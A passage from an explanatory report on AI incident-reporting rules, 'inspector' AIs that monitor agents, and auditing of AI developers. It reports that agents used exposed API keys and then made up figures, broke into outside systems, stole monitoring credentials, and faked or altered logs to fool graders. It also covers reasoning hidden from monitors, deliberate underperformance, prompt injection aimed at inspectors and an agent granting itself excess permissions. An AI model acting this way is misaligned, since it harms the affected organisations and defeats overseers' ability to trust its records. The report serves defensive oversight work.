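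The label affects who handles a case and how soon outsiders hear about it. A security team tries to contain the damage and warn the victim, while alignment researchers try to find out why the model behaved as it did, which can take months and doesn't depend on the victim's help. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out a formal process for the researchers' work. Any employee can flag a case, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate.

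Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks for disclosing incidents. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare access would almost certainly have been a complex case, so under this framework alone OpenAI could still have taken 30 days. A 12-day limit would have required a notice by 27 August.

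ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one of the six cases that OpenAI published with the framework. A model that was asked for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. A researcher would reasonably label this misalignment, but that label can hide the unauthorised use of the key owners' accounts. The owners needed to cancel those keys whatever the model's reasons were.

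A company can avoid the problem by recording the cause and the effect of each incident separately. The cause might be misalignment, a planted instruction or a person's mistake. The effect might be unauthorised access, a disrupted service or no harm to anyone outside the company. The company should decide whom to warn, and how quickly, based only on the effect.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent and mostly concern much greater harm than a downloaded file.

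| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Generally not covered, because the duty applies to models placed on the EU market |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | The same, with categories | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | The code covers a model's whole lifecycle, but only for models under the Act |
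| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Probably covered, because the definitions follow California's |

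The European Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both the European and the Californian term.

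The Medicare access fits none of California's categories. It might count under the European Act if the agent breached laws protecting patients' privacy and OpenAI had placed the model on the EU market. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. Under the EU code it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days, but the main model was an internal research prototype, and the Act excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, also took part, so a regulator could argue either way. Of California's categories, deception comes closest to covering the breach. The state asks developers to say in each report whether the incident involved internal use, so models used only internally are not exempt.

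None of the four rules requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. The deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident, so a company that never searches its old records has little to report. The European Act does the most to address this, because it requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. India's rule for victims has a similar gap. Since 2022 it has required organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, but it doesn't help organisations that never notice.

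Other laws may apply to the same event. If an agent takes personal data covered by the EU's data protection regulation, the organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell its regulator. An organisation in the statistics office's position can't report the breach until the developer warns it. OpenAI says it is developing proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

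### Whether an inspector may file a report itself

These laws put the duty to report on the company and don't specify whether a person must write or approve the report. A company could let its inspector file reports automatically, but it would remain responsible for whatever the inspector sent.

Filing reports automatically makes sense within the company, because a false report only takes up some of a colleague's time. Sending them to other organisations is riskier. The two-stage detector from the earlier example raises about 8 true and 47 false alerts a day. If the inspector reported every one, outside organisations would receive about 17,000 false reports a year. A recipient might take a public service offline or spend days looking for an intruder who was never there. After a few false reports, the recipient would start ignoring all of them, including the true ones. A report sent to the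 wrong address could also tell a stranger how to get into somebody's server.

An automatic report can get the facts right and still mislead. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI incidents, has a summary labelled "AI generated". The summary correctly says that a misconfiguration let Claude enter three organisations' systems, but it describes the risk as AI systems "escaping test environments". Anthropic says that Claude used an open connection and made no deliberate attempt to escape. This error does little harm in a catalogue with a disclaimer, but in a report to a regulator it could prompt an investigation into an escape instead of the misconfiguration.

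Human approval has drawbacks too, as the Medicare delay shows. A reasonable rule would let the inspector write the notice and check each cited log entry, then give a named person 24 hours to send or reject the notice. If that person did nothing, it would go to someone more senior.

Automatic notices to outsiders can work when the recipient can check the claim in seconds and fix the problem easily. GitHub already scans public code for some leaked keys and alerts the company that issued the key, which can test it and cancel it. An inspector could send the same kind of message about the password for moss, giving only the account name and where the password is exposed. Everything else in the spending case can wait for Rao. With a 24-hour limit on approval, the Australian government could have received a first notice about the Medicare portal by 12 August.

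## How the inspector itself can fail

An inspector can send its notice on time and still be wrong. It reads records that the inspected agent helped to write, and it runs on computers that the agent may be able to access. It may also make the same mistakes as the agent, or do damage even when no agent has misbehaved.

### Misleading evidence

Much of the text an inspector reads comes from people and programs it has reason to distrust. In the spending run, the agent wrote the reasoning and the search terms, and strangers wrote the web pages. An ordinary log-analysis program only compares such text with its rules. A language model receives the records and its own instructions as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the evidence as an order or a fact. This means prompt injection can also target the inspector. For example, if the page with the password also said that visiting companies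 may use the account, an inspector that believed it would close the alert.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board full of improper instructions from other agents, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday work. The results are still relevant to inspectors, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the real message board from July, where many messages assigned work to other agents.

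Newer models resist hostile text much better. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. An inspector that read 1,000 such texts a month would obey about 38 of them at the older rate and two at the newer one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an agent reads while working. It estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts would have an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks tried to make an agent do something harmful, such as stealing or deleting data. An attacker who wants an alert closed may only need the inspector to believe a false statement, so these rates could understate the risk for inspectors.

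A company can limit the effect of hostile text by dividing the work between two models. The first reads the raw evidence and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the account, the address and the time. A program checks each field against the logs, and the second model decides from the form without seeing the original text. The form should have no space for free comments, which could carry the hostile text through. Authorisation should come only from the task's written limits. The note on the code page then can't justify closing the alert, because the limits for T-118 allow only run-7f31's credential. But the second model loses context that might explain a harmless action.

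Altered records are harder to deal with, because they may contain no suspicious sentence. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face breach sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs or message logs to hide from automated graders how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI says the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use did not affect the logs that its graders or monitors see.

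This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, about 7%, contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. In a faked call, the transcript misrepresents what a command did. In one case, a command that should have returned one word returned another. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

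Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI means only the logs that a grader or monitor was using at the time. METR says that no grader read the transcripts in this evaluation, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on it. But METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. An inspector reading the same files later would have seen the false results, so METR's finding matters more to a company that searches old runs.

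METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their records, and in the cases it saw they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The Indian Express exaggerates this by reporting that roughly one in five had tried to tamper. Even so, tests of AI investigators leave tampering out. Jajodia and colleagues state that SIABench assumes intact evidence, so its scores don't show how well a model copes with a falsified transcript.

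The remedy is to compare the transcript with records that the agent couldn't write. A hash chain protects an entry from later changes but can't show that it was true when written, so the inspector should also check each tool call against the programs that started on the host and the connections that left it. A mismatch should trigger its own alert. An agent with full control of the host could falsify the host's records too. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Network equipment outside the machine would still record its traffic.

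### Loss of the inspector's own credentials

The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July came from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. According to OpenAI's timeline, they included credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert that day. These sensors are small programs that collect security events and send them to the tool.

OpenAI does not say what the sensor credentials allowed or whether the agents used them. The theft still shows a design fault. One storage service held both the research systems' secrets and the credentials of the tool that monitored those systems, so an agent that broke into the service got both.

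How much harm a stolen credential can do depends on the job it was for.

| Stolen credential | What a thief might be able to do | How to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor's | Send false events in that machine's name | Give each sensor its own credential, which can add events but not read or delete them |
| The inspector's reading account | Learn which actions raised alerts | Use short-lived credentials, issued outside the inspected network |
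| The inspector's administrator account | Switch off sensors or change the rules | Require a physical key and a second person's approval |

Keeping these credentials in a separate store is not enough if the company's ordinary account system can reset them. On 19 July the agents also obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud identity service, which manages accounts and permissions. Anyone who controls such a service may be able to create a new administrator for the inspector without stealing an existing administrator's password. The inspector therefore needs its own account system and log storage that no administrator of the inspected system can change. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack "the control environment itself" and to use controls that don't depend on one another.

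The company can test the separation by making another guarantee that a probe could disprove: "No account in the research environment can read, change or stop the inspector." The tester should start with administrator rights over the whole research environment, since agents reached roughly that position in July. If the tester can reset the inspector's password from there, the guarantee is false.

Sensors should also report at regular intervals, so that a missing report triggers an alarm outside the inspected system. This catches an agent that switches a sensor off, but not one that steals the sensor's credential and keeps sending reports that look harmless. The inspector should therefore compare the reports with the traffic that network equipment records, and investigate mismatches such as a machine that reports no activity while sending out gigabytes of data.

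Full separation costs money and slows legitimate repairs, because staff need a second set of accounts. A small company might buy monitoring from an outside vendor instead, but that helps only if staff can't change the vendor's settings with their everyday login.

### Blind spots shared with the inspected system

Companies often add a second inspector to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses an incident with probability m. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability m². In practice, the same difficult incident may fool both. The correlation r measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two inspectors always miss the same incidents. For two inspectors with the same miss rate, the definition of correlation gives

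r = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m)), which rearranges to P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The table uses a miss rate of 10% for each inspector.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss | Incidents missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second inspector provides only half of its expected benefit. A much worse inspector could do more good if its misses were unrelated to the first inspector's. If it missed 40% of incidents, the pair would miss 4% (0.1 × 0.4), compared with 5.5% for the two better inspectors. So a company that already has a strong language model reading transcripts may gain more from a crude rule about network traffic than from another strong model reading the same transcripts.

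The ALERT-BENCH results described earlier give a rough idea of how much errors can overlap. The five approaches missed between 91 and 158 of the 225 attack alerts. All five missed the same 26 alerts, compared with about nine if their misses had been unrelated. All five used GPT-4.1 and most of the alerts were very similar, so a company can't use this figure to estimate how much the misses of two different models would overlap. Combining the approaches still helped, reducing the number of missed attacks from 91 for the best single approach to 26. But escalating every alert that any of the five flagged would also have passed on more harmless alerts.

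A company can plant events to measure how much its own inspectors' misses overlap. Suppose it plants 300 events, and each of two inspectors misses 30. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about three of the same events. If both miss the same 12 events, the chance that both miss is 4%, and the correlation is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33. This estimate covers only the kinds of attack the company planted, and the inspectors' misses may overlap more on kinds that nobody thought to include.

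An inspector can share blind spots with the agent it inspects as well as with another inspector. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which about 5% of the agents ran on the same model. METR worried that its AI readers' summaries were too charitable about the agents' deception because the readers tended to adopt an agent's viewpoint. METR didn't notice any reader lying, but wasn't confident that it would have. It also thought that reading so many transcripts about collusion might make the readers more inclined to collude.

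METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. But the readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis in six days, using about $400,000 of computing credits, and people could not have examined that much material so quickly. Changing the readers' instructions helped somewhat. A model from another developer might have helped more because it would have been trained differently, though developers may train on much of the same public text.

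Using a different model for the second inspector doesn't help when both inspectors have the same gap in their records or instructions. The Indian Express lists several ways METR thinks a monitor of individual actions can fail, for example because it never receives an action or because its criteria don't cover it. Two inspectors with the same feed and criteria will share both of these failures, so the company should vary the evidence as well as the model, perhaps by giving one inspector the transcripts and the other only the network and host records.

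### Dependence on readable reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model writes down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) disclosed that monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from the information the monitor has, was lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating details.

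OpenAI tested monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths. Full-context monitors, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, read both the reasoning and the actions, so adding the actions did not make up for the lost information. Britain's AI Security Institute also found Astra's reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

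The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text, which may limit undetected misbehaviour to tasks that need little written reasoning. But Astra can do more of these tasks than earlier models. The institute's results suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

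The cause remains uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, as did the ability to work without written reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

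OpenAI says its main protection is alignment, meaning that the model doesn't try to break the rules, with monitoring as an additional layer. As evidence, it reran 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions in simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, so Astra's lower count could partly reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect. To use invented detection rates, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and lower monitorability would explain most of the apparent improvement. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour most relevant to unauthorised access.

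Tests that count actions avoid this problem. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable service that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges with accidental internet access, however, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This is good evidence for writing limits down, and a reason not to rely on alignment alone. Astra also often suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour in real work could be better or worse.

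OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak says chain-of-thought monitoring has "no good substitute now", according to The Stack. OpenAI is studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity, and training methods that keep reasoning readable without teaching the model to hide things.

Korbak's warning applies more to some kinds of misbehaviour than others. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually obvious without reading the agent's reasoning, whereas deliberate underperformance can look like an honest mistake. Unauthorised access falls between the two. In the spending run, logging in with a stranger's password breaks a written limit whatever the agent was thinking. If the agent had used its own credential to collect files for a purpose nobody approved, each download might look normal, and the reasoning could be the only sign of a problem.

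A company can measure how much its inspector relies on the agent's reasoning by running it on the same planted events twice, once with the reasoning and once without. Suppose the inspector catches 285 of 300 events with the reasoning and 240 without it. The 45 extra misses show where the company needs tighter written limits or better records. The company should repeat the comparison for every new model and treat missing reasoning as a failed check, since an almost empty chain of thought after hours of work is no evidence that the agent behaved well.

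### Damage from the inspector's own powers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon ran partly inside the core of Windows, which let it observe other programs closely but meant that an error could stop the whole computer. The new detection rules used 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, so Windows computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

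No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's checks before release missed the error, and the company sent the update to customers without first trying it on a small group. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. CrowdStrike later introduced gradual releases and gave customers more control over when they received such updates.

An inspector AI that can stop agents and cancel credentials could cause a similar outage inside a company. Suppose a faulty rule makes it stop every new session at a company with a million sessions a day. In 78 minutes it would stop about 54,000 sessions, which would cost around $2.7 million at $50 for each false halt. If the company had applied the rule to only 1% of sessions for the first hour, the rule would have stopped about 420, costing roughly $21,000, and staff would probably have noticed the fault. The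 same precaution should apply to a new model or a change in the inspector's instructions, because either can alter its decisions as much as a new rule can.

If a rule responds to an attack already under way, releasing it gradually would leave 99% of sessions unprotected for the first hour. The company could instead apply an urgent rule everywhere but limit it at first to sending alerts or pausing agents in a way that staff can reverse. A cap of 50 automatic halts would contain a faulty rule, but it would also have left most of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face running. Reaching the cap should therefore page someone who can lift it within minutes. Irreversible actions, such as deleting an agent's files, need a much lower cap or a person's approval every time.

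An inspector can also misuse its access when its rules are sound, because it is an agent with a task to finish. Two of the serious cases in OpenAI's simulation of Astra involved work much like an inspector's. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. When another user asked for an automated helper to monitor failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Neither user had clearly authorised these actions. Flagged cases were rare, but an inspector usually starts with more access than a coding agent and sees more passwords.

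The inspector therefore needs written limits of its own. For the spending investigation, they might read:

```
inspector    insp-02, investigating the alert on run-7f31
valid        18 June, 10:04 to 14:00
may read     transcript and logs for run-7f31, limits for T-118
may do       pause run-7f31
may not      use any credential found in the evidence
otherwise    ask Ellis
```

The ban on using credentials matters because the transcript contains the password for moss. An inspector that logged in to see which other files the account could open would itself be gaining unauthorised access to the server. A separate program should enforce the limits and report any attempt to break them to Ellis, through a channel the inspector can't edit or switch off.

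## Who checks the inspector and answers for its reports

An inspector's findings go to a person. Rao gets the report on the spending run, and Ellis hears if the inspector breaks its own limits. Neither has time to repeat the investigation, so both must decide how far to trust a program that is usually right.

### The person who reads the report

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as Rao would by closing the alert because the inspector wrongly reported the login as authorised. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the program didn't flag it. Omissions are harder to notice because nobody receives a report to disagree with.

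The strength of automation bias is uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker where experts did work that resembled their own, as they did in all four studies that found none. Experienced security analysts may therefore resist bad advice better than the overall results suggest. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts with a new AI assistant at first checked all of its suggestions by hand. It is harder to keep checking after months in which the assistant has nearly always been right.

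Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that more than 95% of an intrusion detection system's alarms are often false, and that few experiments have measured how this affects analysts. Lucas Layman and William Roden measured this effect in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023). Participants acted as analysts and sorted simulated alarms into true and false. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group's median precision was 47% lower and its members were 40% slower, but the groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they recognised.

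The second group's larger share of false alarms could explain most of the fall in precision. Suppose analysts in both groups accept 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. Among 100 alarms, the first group would accept 40 true and 10 false, a precision of 80%. The second would accept about 11 true and 17 false, a precision of 39%. Precision would fall by about half even though the analysts were equally skilled. The slowdown is better evidence that frequent false alarms hurt analysts' performance, though false alarms may simply take longer to judge.

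An experiment like this can't reproduce the fatigue of months of night shifts. Anthropic's test of permission requests came closer, since people who had already answered many requests were less likely to refuse the dangerous command.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater concern than hallucination. Many were willing to adopt the tools anyway because their competitors were doing so. One wanted models tuned to "tend more towards false positives". This would mean fewer wrongly closed alerts, but it would also add to the volume of alerts that causes fatigue.

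### Reports that sound right

Compare two reports that an inspector might write about the spending run:

```
version A   The login is consistent with the office's data-sharing
            practice. The account was valid and the download was
            proportionate to the task. No further action is needed.
```

version B   The agent logged in as "moss" (tool call 10:03:31).
            Neither T-118 nor the password store mentions moss.
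            Unknown: whether Rao had an informal agreement.
            Call Rao before closing.
```

Version A reads better, but it is wrong. It gives a reason for each conclusion, but Rao could not look up any of them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and a model can write one as easily for a false conclusion as for a true one. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Version B meets that condition because Rao can open the tool call and search the task's limits in a minute.

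Links to evidence help only if they lead to the exact record. A link to a 50,000-token transcript looks like support but leaves the reader to search for the evidence. When the inspector reports an uncertainty, it should also state what would settle it. "Confidence 85%" is of little use to Rao unless the company has checked that about 85% of such verdicts are correct.

For the most serious alerts, the company can ask the reader to record a decision before seeing the inspector's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it reduces over-reliance on the AI. It also takes up time that the inspector was supposed to save, so the company can't use it on every alert.

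It takes less work to have staff recheck a sample of closed alerts without seeing the inspector's verdicts. Suppose the inspector closes 1,000 alerts a day and staff recheck 20, which takes one person most of a shift. After 15 days without finding a mistake, they can conclude that probably no more than 1% of closures are wrong, but that could still mean ten missed incidents a day. The sample should include more of the risky closures, such as those where the inspector's searches returned nothing. In ALERT-BENCH, one agent closed nearly every attack alert of that kind.

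The company can also measure its reviewers' automation bias by planting wrong closures. If reviewers catch 32 of 40 when they can't see the verdict but only 22 of 40 similar ones when they can, seeing the verdict is probably making them miss errors. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes a larger version of this experiment, which would compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure while varying the reasoning, source citations and confidence indicators they see.

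Replacing the human reviewer with a second language model doesn't remove the problem. *Trusting the Tool* applies the same ideas to models that audit code and examines whether they rely too much on another security tool's assurances. A reviewing model may accept "no further action is needed" as readily as a tired analyst would, so it should also reach its own verdict before it sees the inspector's.

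### The dispute over AI policing AI

If people are slow and inattentive, the obvious response is to use more AI. Daryl Plummer of Gartner argues in Computer Weekly that keeping a person in the loop may work for isolated uses but that "there aren't enough humans to oversee everything AI is doing". Gartner expects guardian agents to account for at least 10 to 15% of agentic AI markets by 2030, though Plummer calls them only one part of a layered approach.

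Steve Wilson, chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, doubts that it is practical to have one AI system check every prompt sent to another. In Computer Weekly's 2025 interview *Exabeam*, he says this could "perhaps double the cost of your system" and add several seconds to each request. He also thinks filters will keep missing hostile prompts, since attackers can write them in another language or in emojis, or hide them in images and audio. He would rather record how each agent normally behaves and look for changes, much as companies already do to catch dishonest employees.

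The disagreement is limited, because Wilson also says that AI is "absolutely part of the answer". His cost estimate fits a design in which a model about as large as the one being checked reads everything before it runs. Later systems avoid much of that cost, according to OpenAI's figures for its own monitoring and auto-review. The delay matters only for a checker that blocks actions. Wilson prefers an anomaly detector, which, like others of its kind, can learn to treat regular misbehaviour as normal.

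Both men work for companies with something to sell. Exabeam makes software that tracks behaviour, along with AI agents that investigate alerts, and Gartner sells research and advice to companies deciding what to buy. Gartner's forecast is also about spending, so guardian agents could take 15% of the market and still miss most unauthorised access.

Wilson describes the underlying problem as "turtles all the way down", because a program that watches another program seems to need a watcher of its own. The chain can stop at checks that require no intelligence, such as planting an event and seeing whether the detector raises an alert. A person can count the results without understanding how the detector works. The team whose detector is being tested shouldn't be the only one running these checks.

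### Who can check a developer

A developer that builds the model, runs the inspector and decides what to disclose has a conflict of interest at each step. It could make its record look better without lying, by leaving an awkward workload unmonitored, accepting weak reasons for closing alerts, or classifying a break-in as a research finding. Each choice may have an honest explanation, but an outsider who sees only the final count of incidents can't tell whether it does.

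Four kinds of checker could look behind that count.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function | Potentially everything, all year | Reports to the board, but the company is its employer | Findings normally stay inside |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract or law provides | A separate firm, but the company usually chooses and pays it | The public may get a redacted report |
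| Embedded outside evaluator | Close to a staff member's, while the arrangement lasts | Has another employer, but may depend on the developer's goodwill | May see much that it can't publish |
| Public inspector | Whatever the law lets it demand, or the developer volunteers | No commercial stake, though politicians may apply pressure | Can keep secrets, sometimes exempt from public-records requests |

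Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that reporting directly to the board gives internal auditors some independence as well as deep access. They divide the work into audits of models, of the surrounding systems and of governance. Checking an inspector AI would mainly be part of the systems audit, which also covers access controls, logging and incident response. Systems audits stay valid longer than tests of a model's behaviour because logging changes more slowly than models do. Ordinary IT auditors also already have many of the skills these audits require. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and controls which of them see the most sensitive material.

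In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance. They want outside firms whose lead auditors hold no shares in the developer, with waiting periods for people who move between the audit firm and the developer. They also warn that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still soften its findings to win next year's contract.

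Auditors in a small industry will find it hard to avoid depending on a single client. Other professions often become concerned when one client supplies 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only AI developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. Few developers are near the frontier, so Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger audit market, but that doesn't weaken the argument about dependence on fees.

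It would be sensible for internal auditors to sample the inspector's work throughout the year and for outsiders to test both the inspector and the auditors. The outsiders should choose which alerts to review and plant their own test events. If they test only cases that the developer selected, their results will reflect the developer's judgement about what to show them.

### Four levels of assurance

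Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The table's last column applies them to an inspector.

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss | What an inspector could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; access through an API and some private information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Results of fixed probes, largely on the company's word |
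| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Open and closed alerts to sample, and results on events the auditor planted |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | A live feed of alerts, changed settings and gaps in coverage |
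| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Records that auditors can trace to the machine that made them, and prove unaltered |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. The last two dates depended on heavy investment. All the cost estimates are very uncertain.

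The difference between the first two levels matters a lot for an inspector. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept a developer's statement that it monitors all its agents, while an AAL-2 auditor would check it against a sample of runs. METR's estimate of the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring came from work on site, and nobody could have produced it through an API.

An accurate audit can still mislead people about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-run system and readers assume the others are similar. For example, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents covered nearly all coding traffic while agents in unmonitored evaluations were preparing to break into Hugging Face.

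Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lose its status automatically when one of them changes. An inspector could track these conditions well. If the auditor approved a monitor that covered 95% of runs, and coverage then fell to 80% because a new training cluster wasn't connected, the inspector could notify the auditor the same day.

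AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring works. An inspector's own records can't show this, however detailed they are, so the auditor needs independent tests of the inspector before relying on its feed. At AAL-4, red teams attack the verification tools as well as the systems they verify.

### Letting outsiders in safely

An auditor who examines an inspector poses the same kind of security risk as a tester, because the auditor sees live passwords and a list of the attacks the inspector missed. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security research institute. They held three workshops and drew on 39 experts to match six types of access with seven kinds of security risk. The types of access range from simple queries to access to the computing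 infrastructure.

The risks include model theft and accidental exposure. Two others apply directly to an auditor with access to security logs. Someone could steal the auditor's login ("credential compromise"), or the auditor could still get in after the work has ended ("access persistence"). The remedies, such as narrow permissions and expiring access, resemble those for agents. Hurel and colleagues assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both, which keeps each from assuming that the other has dealt with it.

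The severity ratings are expert judgements and don't measure how often such breaches happen. Google supported the project. It doesn't cover government regulators, so it can't show what access a public inspector should have.

Securing the auditor's account can also conflict with keeping the audit independent. The developer will want to log everything the auditor does, in case somebody steals the account. But those logs would show the developer's staff which alerts the auditor was examining and which events it had planted, so they could prepare for the test. Brundage and colleagues say the audited company should not be able to observe or influence tests. The logs could instead go to a third party, which would watch for signs of theft and give the developer the details only after the test or during an emergency.

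### Promises and laws in 2026

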